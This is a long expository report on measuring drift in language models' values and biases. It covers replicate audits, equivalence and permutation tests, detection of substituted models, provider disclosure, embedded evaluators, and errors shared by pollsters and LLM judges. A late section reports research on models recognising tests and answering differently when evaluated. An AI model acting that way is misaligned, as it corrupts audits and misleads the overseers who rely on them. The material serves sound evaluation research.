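The choice of names adds further doubt. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, warn that names can signal education, income or citizenship as well as race or ethnicity, and recommend testing how people perceive names before using them. Facchini generated the 36 names with GPT-4o and did not test them. Across the models in the study, leaving out one name changed a group's effect by up to 0.19.

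The joint test's p-value may be somewhat too low. Standard errors that allow for clustering tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. Facchini tested the individual effects with a bootstrap designed for few clusters, but the joint test's p-value matches the standard F distribution. Facchini also formulated the hypothesis after collecting both September waves, and describes the result as consistent with the theory rather than a confirmation of it.

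### A second run after five weeks

Neither test accounts for the possibility that an unchanged system gives different answers on different days. An auditor needs replicate runs to check for this. Facchini repeated the September 2026 audit five weeks later with the same code and settings. GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.38, compared with 0.37 in September, so the fall of 0.10 over the previous year was ten times as large as the change over five weeks.

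That ratio exaggerates the contrast. With 5,400 calls per run, sampling alone makes two runs of an unchanged model differ by about 0.03 on average, so a difference of 0.01 was partly luck. Averaging all nine effects gives a steadier comparison: they moved by 0.13 between the two Septembers and by 0.04 in the five weeks, a ratio of about three.

The other models moved more in the same five weeks:

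| Model | Elite premium, 14 Sept 2026 | Elite premium, 18 Oct 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | +0.01 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 0.57 | +0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | +0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.34 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

The typical change (the square root of the average squared change) is 0.12, so GPT-4.1's fall of 0.10 in a year would be unremarkable for this group. It could still be unusual for GPT-4.1 if that model is steadier than the others, but one replicate is too little to show this. Partial pooling, the method used for pollsters with few polls, would put GPT-4.1's normal movement between its own replicate and the group's average.

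Claude's rise is the hardest to interpret. It remained significant at the name level after correction (p = 0.009), and Facchini found no announcement of a change in that period. In euros, the elite premium nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000. Offers of exactly €420,000 went from 4.7% of answers to 28.2%. The October run also sped up partway through. The first five repetitions of the prompts took 48 minutes, and the other 20 took 18. Anthropic may have changed how it served the model, or Claude's answers may vary this much from day to day. Another run in the same week of October could have helped distinguish these explanations.

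GPT-5.6's premium changed almost as much within a single run, rising from 0.27 in the first half of the September run to 0.42 in the second. An auditor who treated the halves as separate waves would have reported an increase of more than 50%. Facchini attributes this to instability, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the 32 checks of this kind. The model used only 17 different amounts in the run, so choosing one of them slightly more often can noticeably change the average.

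The time of day and day of the week could also affect results. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in its scores. A weekly cycle probably doesn't explain GPT-4.1's change, because the results of Facchini's October run, on a Sunday, were closer to those from a Monday five weeks earlier than to those from the Sunday run in 2025.

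Some variation appears within hours. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, repeatedly sent byte-identical ranking requests to a date-stamped model version and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 on different days, both far below the 0.99 they had required in advance. Without the same-day repeats, they might have mistaken ordinary noise for overnight drift.

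Many runs on one occasion do not solve this problem. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. A measure of the evaluator's influence on the agents averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper infers that OpenAI silently updated the model. But the 16 runs cover only two occasions, so they show little about how much the result normally varies between months.

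Spreading the calls over several days costs nothing extra. Suppose an elite premium varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.08, which would produce five-week changes about as large as those in the table. If an auditor makes 5,400 calls in each wave and the daily variations are independent, the 95% margin of error on the change between waves is:

1.96 × √(2 × (0.08²/days + 0.027²))

The 0.027 is the sampling error of a wave.

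| How the auditor makes the 5,400 calls | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|
| All on one day | ±0.23 |
| Over 5 days | ±0.12 |
| Over 25 days | ±0.09 |

Facchini's design would suit this, because each of the 25 repetitions of the 216 prompts could run on a different day.

### When an audit finds no change

At the 5% threshold, five of GPT-4.1's nine effects show no significant change when the test counts calls, and none of the nine shows a significant change when it counts names. This does not show that those effects stayed the same, because a non-significant result can mean either that any difference is negligible or that the data are too noisy to reveal a meaningful one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

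An equivalence test can separate these cases. The researcher first chooses the smallest change that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a change at least that large in either direction. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen bounds. Facchini tried bounds of ±0.20, or roughly €7,000 on an average offer of about €118,000. The intervals below are approximate, calculated from the published call-level results:

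| Effect | Change over the year | 90% interval | Change detected? | Change of 0.20 ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| Roma name | −0.07 | −0.17 to 0.03 | No | Yes |
| Kurdish name | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.01 | No | No |
| French name | −0.30 | −0.40 to −0.20 | Yes | No |

The test for a change uses the wider 95% interval, which just includes zero for Kurdish names, so the data are consistent with both no change and a change of 0.20. For the elite premium, by contrast, the audit detected a change at the call level and showed that it was smaller than 0.20. Whether such a change matters depends on the bound. At ±0.10, none of the nine effects passes the equivalence test.

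*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the bound before seeing the data, which makes it easier to defend. Facchini set neither bound in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from the bias reported by an earlier study, a penalty of 0.067 positions when models ranked four applicants. None of their 36 comparisons found a significant bias. For hiring, after collecting extra data, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions for Black applicants. For lending and medical triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could not rule out a bias of 0.067 positions there.

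GPT-4.1's name-level tests also had limited statistical power. For a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in an origin group's effect, the change had to be at least 0.26 to 0.35, depending on the group. Correcting for nine tests raised that minimum to between 0.34 and 0.47. The French effect fell by 0.30, and the audit could easily have missed a real change of that size. The lack of significant name-level changes is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1's preferences were stable.

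Equivalence tests can also give false reassurance if they ignore variation between runs. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their bounds leave it out, and Facchini's call-level intervals also omit it. If GPT-4.1 varied between days as much as the five models did on average, its interval for the elite premium would be about three times as wide and would no longer fit within ±0.20.

### From one model to its successor

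Facchini's other main comparison was between the 2025 models and the successors their providers offered in 2026. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs, which included models from five companies and the October replicates. It was also generally positive for other businesses. When Facchini tested six models on six pitches in October, the premium was positive in 35 of the 36 model-pitch combinations and statistically significant in 33.

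The size of the premium was much less stable, and the answer to whether it grew depends on the units:

| Original and successor | Premium as Cohen's d | Premium in euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

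Mistral's premium more than doubled when measured by Cohen's d but fell in euros. The standard deviation of the offers dropped from €106,000 to €39,000, so a smaller gap became larger relative to the spread. OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros, while its d fell slightly. Cohen's d measures how clearly a preference stands out from the model's other variation, and the euro figure measures what founders would gain or lose. An auditor who reports only one measure could miss a change or get its direction wrong.

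The nine effects, taken as a set, differed between original and successor in all four pairs. For the elite premium in euros, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction across all the comparisons, and the form of that preference also changed. DeepSeek V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, while V4 Pro funded them 33 points more often, at about 91% against 57%. Among founders who received money, the elite premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who tracked only investment size would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds, although the average gap, counting rejections as zero, had more than doubled.

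Only the two OpenAI models answered on the same day. The other originals were no longer available to Facchini in September 2026, so those comparisons can't separate the change of model from any drift in the original over the year. Timing affected the OpenAI comparison, where GPT-5.6's premium was €12,021 larger than GPT-4.1's on the same day, but only €8,037 larger than GPT-4.1's a year earlier.

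Thirteen months may also be too short to see a preference change direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with White-sounding names to a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, showed no significant preference. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White-sounding names. The study includes only one model from 2023, so it can't show that earlier models in general favoured White-sounding names.

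Training may explain why models from different companies lean in the same direction and why that direction can reverse. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that 29 models generally favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. These tendencies were weak before alignment training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves towards users, and stronger after it. If companies change that training in similar ways, their next models could all shift in the same direction. It is safest to compare a model with its successor while both are available, which for GPT-4.1 means before 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut it down.

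## Finding out whether the provider changed the model

An auditor can compare a model with its successor while both are available only if they know the switch is coming, and providers don't always give much warning. An auditor who suspects an unannounced change can test the system's answers for signs that something changed between two dates, or look for records of what the provider changed.

### Testing whether the answers changed

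A two-sample test estimates how often an unchanged system would produce two sets of answers as different as the ones an auditor collected. Suppose the auditor asks a chatbot the same yes-or-no question ten times in April and ten times in October, and it answers yes nine times in April and three times in October. The simplest measure of the distance between the two sets is the difference in the share of yes answers, here 60 percentage points.

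If the chatbot has not changed, the labels "April" and "October" are interchangeable. The auditor can therefore shuffle them and recalculate the gap to see what chance alone produces. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 answers into two groups of ten, and 3,652 of them give a gap of at least 60 points in either direction. The p-value is 3,652/184,756, or about 2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With eight yes answers in April instead of nine, the p-value would be 7%.

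Longer answers need a different distance measure. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how similar pairs of answers are. Ten answers from each date give 45 pairs within April and 100 pairs with one answer from April and one from October. If nothing has changed, the two sets of similarities should look alike. They measure the distance between the sets with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum.

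The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two dates many times and recalculates the distance each time. Shuffling the similarities themselves would be a mistake, because each answer belongs to many pairs and one odd answer affects them all. If B is the number of shuffles and c is the number that give a distance at least as large as the real one, then:

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

If 19 of 999 shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real data, p is 20/1,000, or 2%. The procedure reuses the answers the auditor already has, so it needs no more calls to the model, which are usually the main cost.

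The choice of distance determines which changes the test can detect. If a chatbot gave only moderate answers in April and strong answers split evenly between the two sides in October, its average position would be the same and a test of averages would find nothing. A comparison of similarities could detect the wider spread. Rauba and colleagues caution that a negative result means only that the chosen measure showed no detectable shift in meaning.

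The shuffle also assumes that an unchanged system behaves the same on every date, so the test will flag the ordinary variation between runs that Facchini's repeat audits suggest. A distance measured over a year is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the distance between two replicate runs.

### Detecting substituted models

Much of the research on these tests addresses a different worry, that a company hosting an open-weight model might secretly serve a cheaper one. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed model equality testing, which compares an API's answers with answers from the published weights. Using about ten answers per prompt, their best test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77% against the altered models they tried. When they tested 31 commercial endpoints, or addresses where a host serves a model, 11 gave answers that differed detectably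 from those of Meta's published weights.

A difference from the published weights does not prove dishonesty. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts can serve the same model in different ways, so a test that uses one reference set-up may wrongly flag those choices as substitution. It sets a maximum false-alarm rate of 10% for every honest host in the evaluation.

A dishonest host can also send only some requests to the cheaper model, which is harder to detect. In an audit of values, the effect could be tiny. If the genuine model gives right-leaning answers 50% of the time and the substitute does so 60% of the time, sending one request in ten to the substitute raises the measured share only from 50% to 51%.

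*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a host could also spot specially constructed test queries and answer them with the genuine model. Its method was more likely than earlier ones to detect a compressed version of Google's Gemma 2 model, including when only some of the answers came from that version.

Auditors cannot make any of these comparisons for closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose weights are not published. They can only compare a system's current behavior with its past behavior, which makes regular monitoring more important.

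### Checking every hour

Monitoring can be very cheap. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. Log probabilities for a single token provide information that would otherwise take many sampled answers to estimate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used log probabilities to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks cost $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

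The monitoring found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. Frequent checks need a strict threshold because hourly tests at the usual 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year at each unchanged endpoint. The method therefore tracks the running mean and standard deviation of its results over 100 samples, which shows how much an endpoint normally varies.

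Where an API does not return log probabilities, an auditor can look for prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two next tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) calls these border inputs. They work best at a low temperature. If the model's raw scores for two tokens differ by Δ and the temperature is T, the probability of the higher-scoring one is:

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

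Suppose an update changes Δ from +0.01 to −0.01, a tiny shift that reverses the order of the two tokens. The last column below shows how many answers you need on each date for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level.

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after | Answers needed on each date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 49.75% | about 157,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | about 1,600 |
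| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | about 15 |

The published method detected changes about as well as methods that use log probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's output. But an auditor cannot always choose the temperature. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, did not accept a temperature setting in Facchini's audit.

### When the change has nothing to do with values

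Tests this sensitive will detect many changes that don't affect a model's values. For example, new hardware or a software update can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, without necessarily changing its answers about taxation.

In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A compiler bug could remove the most likely next token from consideration. The routing error affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, so a test's result would have depended heavily on when the auditor ran it.

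All three faults changed what users received, and a good two-sample test could have detected them. They would count as value drift only if they moved Claude's answers in one direction on some set of questions, and stray Thai characters do not obviously do that. The faults could still produce a false political shift. Suppose 70% of a model's answers lean left and 30% lean right, and a fault garbles one answer in ten at random. If the judge labels garbled answers neutral, the shares fall to 63% and 27%, and the left's lead shrinks from 40 points to 36.

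The cheap tests can also miss real changes. A new filter that applies only to questions about elections would leave the log probabilities of an unrelated prompt unchanged, and a new system prompt in the ChatGPT app would not affect tests through the API. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the faults of 2025, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The cheap tests are therefore most useful as an alarm. When one detects a change, the auditor can repeat the full audit of values immediately and again a few days later, to see whether the answers moved in a consistent direction and stayed there.

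### What providers disclose

An alarm shows roughly when a change happened but not what caused it, so the auditor also needs the provider's records. Facchini reviewed 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and contracts of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI. The audit used Together AI to access DeepSeek's models. The table shows how much notice the firms promise before retiring a generally available model, and what happened to models in the audit.

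| Provider or host | Promised notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 got 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411 got 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek V3.1 left the service on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash got 3.5 months |

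OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Customers have little recourse, because none of the contracts guarantees a stable model or notice of changes to one. Anthropic, for instance, promises 60 days' notice in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Facchini was the only coder and had help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms.

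A model's name also doesn't reliably identify the model behind it. Four of the six firms use aliases, general names that they redirect to newer models over time, and Mistral warns that users of an alias may be affected without notice. Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash in October 2026 and announced the change in its changelog, but the model's replies did not mention it. The newer version favoured founders from elite universities more strongly than the older one, with a Cohen's d of 0.61 compared with 0.41. An auditor who kept using the old name and did not read the changelog could have reported that Gemini 3.7 had developed a stronger bias.

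Four firms also offer pinned names, which should always refer to the same version. Only Anthropic promises this without qualification for the model itself, and its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. On 1 July 2026, it put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same weights but a new safety filter. OpenAI says it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

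Providers usually publish dates for retirements and redirects but not for changes in how they serve an existing model. Their documentation can therefore confirm that such changes happen, but not whether one happened between two particular waves. Recording the model name in each response helps detect redirects. In Facchini's audit, however, Claude's results changed within five weeks while the name in the responses stayed the same, so recording the name would not have explained the change.

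### Audits that stay valid for a year

Some laws rely on audits of systems that can change at this pace. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use AI tools in hiring to have them independently audited for bias. An audit can serve as evidence for up to a year, which is longer than any notice period Facchini found. If a provider announced a model's retirement the day after an audit and gave 60 days' notice, the audit would describe an unavailable model for about ten months of that year.

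Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company that offers a high-risk AI system to monitor it throughout its lifetime. Such monitoring suits a changing model better than a yearly audit does, but the company may have built its system on a model that another firm controls. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to that model, so the company may have to discover them through its own tests.

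Facchini proposes that a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the server's fingerprint (a code that identifies its configuration) should also trigger a new audit. This works only if someone detects or discloses the event. A fixed schedule is still a useful backstop, since providers do not give dates for most changes to how they serve a model.

Another proposal is to audit a provider's successive models as a group, because a tendency may outlast any one of them. Such an audit would have captured the direction of the preference for elite universities but not its size, and claims of drift are often about size.

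### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, a few outside evaluators have had access to internal records. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team's access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six evaluators publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

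METR's November 2026 report, which estimated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows how much these redactions can matter. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

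Anthropic says it withheld some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the omitted material could speed up other AI developers. White declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

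OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Their access is narrower and differs by project, as shown by the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and given in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training.

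| Assessor | What it studies | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from that run |
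| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internal workings of models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

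Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some.

Critics find these terms too restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved.

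The most useful record for checking a claim of value drift would be a version history listing the weights, system prompt, filters and settings that users received on each date. Neither the terms Mowshowitz quotes nor Transluce's terms mention such a history. Checkpoints show how a model developed during training, but not when the provider deployed it or what instructions the provider added. METR's broader access at Anthropic might include version histories, but its November report was about the pace of research.

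Providers have less reason to keep version histories secret than to keep training methods secret. A competitor would learn little from the date of a routing change, though the exact contents of a safety filter could help someone get around it. An embedded evaluator could confirm that a change took place on a given date without revealing what changed. That would show, for example, whether Anthropic altered how it served Claude Fable 5.1 between Facchini's runs of 14 September and 18 October.

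## Errors that all evaluators share

Evaluators can share errors, just as pollsters covering the same election race often miss in the same direction. An auditor without access to a provider's records may therefore be misled if they conclude that a model probably changed because several evaluators report the same shift.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections for president, senator and governor. It used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, when opinion had little time to change. The typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the reported margins of error implied. The usual 95% intervals contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls.

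They then separated the error common to all polls of one election from the error that varied between polls. The common error averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governor's races and 1.2 in presidential races. When they ran the same model on simulated unbiased polls, the estimated common error was only 0.2 points.

Across all the elections, the polls favoured neither party on average. The error they shared changed direction between elections, so subtracting a historical average would not have removed it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that the shared error arises because pollsters miss similar groups of people, use similar rules to predict who will vote and make similar adjustments.

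German polls show the same pattern. *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (Selb, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers 5,240 polls from the run-up to eight national elections between 1994 and 2021. The average bias on election day was about 1.5 points per party, ranging from 0.9 for the Greens to 3.2 for the Christian Democrats. In 2005 every polling firm greatly overestimated the Christian Democrats. Individual firms' house effects were weak by comparison.

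The size of the shared error is uncertain. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2022) argues that earlier estimates were too extreme by about 10% for presidential races and 25% for Senate races, because simpler models counted some real movement in opinion as polling error. But it still found that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in both the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

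Knowing about a shared error does not necessarily fix it. After 2016, American pollsters took care to adjust for education, and some also adjusted for party. Gelman (2021) notes in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* that even the polls that made all these adjustments were off by about 2 points in 2020.

### Why more evaluators stop helping

Suppose that each of J evaluators makes an error with two parts, one that all of them share and one that is private to each. If the private parts are independent, the error of their average is:

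error variance = shared variance + private variance / J

With a typical shared error of 2 points and a typical private error of 3, this gives:

| Evaluators | Error variance | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 9 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 4 + 2.25 | 2.5 points |
| 9 | 4 + 1 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 4 + 0.09 | 2.0 points |

The error never falls below 2 points, however many evaluators take part.

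Disagreement between evaluators shows only the errors they don't share. The results of nine evaluators would scatter by about 3 points, so an analyst who treated that scatter as the whole error would report a standard error of 3/√9 = 1 point, which is less than half the true figure.

A constant bias cancels from a measured change, so what matters for a claim of drift is how much the shared error moves. If its typical size is 2 points in both waves and r is the correlation between the waves, it adds a typical error to the measured change of:

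2 × √(2(1 − r))

| Correlation between waves | Error in the measured change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points |
| 0 | 2.8 points |

Adding evaluators does not reduce these figures either. At a correlation of 0.5, the shared error distorts the trend as much as the level.

### Swings caused by who answers the poll

Polls from the 2012 American presidential campaign are an example of a shared error that changed over time. After Barack Obama did badly in the first debate with Mitt Romney on 3 October, the polls swung sharply. Pew Research Center had Obama ahead by 51% to 42% in mid-September and tied at 46% a few days after the debate.

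Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, noticed that the votes Pew's respondents recalled casting four years earlier had also shifted. The share who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for John McCain, the Republican, rose from 32% to 37%. Either people's memories had changed or more Republicans were answering. Pew interviewed different people each time, so its data could not show which.

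A poll can swing just because the mix of people who respond changes. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support Obama. A sample with equal numbers of each puts his support at 50%. If some Democrats get discouraged and stop answering, so that the sample is 45% Democratic and 55% Republican, the figure drops to 46% even though nobody has changed their mind.

To test this explanation, Gelman and colleagues used a daily survey on the Xbox games console. They analysed 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate and had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they joined. When they adjusted for age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support fell by 6 points in four days, much as it had in the media polls. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, it fell by only 2 to 3 points. They estimated that 0.5% of the electorate switched from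 Obama to Romney around the debate and 0.2% switched the other way.

The Xbox panel was 93% male, so its results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. But a panel run by the research organisation RAND, which paid its members and got answers from about 80% of them, also showed much smaller swings than Pew's polls.

Democrats disheartened by a debate were less willing to answer any pollster, so most pollsters would have recorded the larger swing, and their agreement made it look more real than it was. Audits of a chatbot don't have this problem, but other factors can push all of their results in the same direction at the same time.

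### Models that recognise a test

A model may answer differently when it detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models were shown 413 transcripts from tests, including surveys of moral and cultural values, and 333 from ordinary use, and were asked questions such as whether the conversation arose from a genuine need. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

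In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.83 for GPT-5.4, and Google's rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus is a larger model than Haiku, so size may explain some of the increase.

These scores measure an ability that the models show when asked. An auditor needs to know whether models notice without being asked, and whether it changes their answers. The evidence on noticing is mixed:

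- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.
- *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found such signs in less than 5% of the written reasoning of 11 out of 15 models, in every condition it tried.
- For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model did not always put its recognition into words, so counts based on written reasoning can be too low.

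There is less evidence that recognition changes behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which altering the internal signals that models use to recognise tests changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but Anthropic saw only modest effects in Sonnet 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found no more drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. But that study used two small models, its questions averaged 6 out of 7 for resembling a test, and it had no questions from real users for comparison.

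Even a modest effect could matter for a claim of drift, because recognition is becoming more common. Suppose a chatbot gives right-leaning answers 50% of the time to ordinary users and 40% of the time when it recognises a test:

| | April version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test questions it recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Right-leaning answers in real use | 50% | 50% |
| Right-leaning answers in the audit | 48% | 42% |

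The audit reports a 6-point shift to the left that no user would notice. The model's recognition of test questions has biased both the level and the trend, and any evaluator using similar questions would report much the same shift. The deployed system has changed, since it now answers test questions differently, but it would be wrong to conclude that its answers to the public have shifted.

### The same few judges

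In the 2026 audits of political slant that used language models as judges, the judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Judges can differ widely in leniency and still make mistakes on the same answers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. On 51 pairs, all nine judges were wrong. If judges with the same error rates had made their errors independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair.

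The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The design effect, which measured how much information was lost in Facchini's repeated calls about one name, also applies to judges. For nine judges it is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or about 4.1, so the effective number of independent judges was 9/4.1, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

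Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the judges may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority view. That can't explain the whole result, because the effective number of judges was also about two when they chose the better of two chatbot answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found 3.5 effective judges out of ten. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

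Neither study tested judges on political slant, where the correlation could be higher or lower. If the judges share a fixed lean, it biases the level of every evaluator's results but mostly cancels out of the trend. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses this argument to support keeping one imperfect judge throughout, but makes an exception for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots. For example, if all the judges regard a certain kind of loaded wording as neutral, no evaluator will detect when a chatbot starts using it.

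A shared judge can also create a false trend. Suppose five evaluators use the same judge, and its provider updates it in a way that raises the share of answers it labels right-leaning by 4 percentage points. All five evaluators will report a shift of about that size in the same month. Each could find the cause by rescoring its old answers with the updated judge, but an analyst who saw only the published results would see five audits that agree and no sign of a problem.

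### Questions that enter the training data

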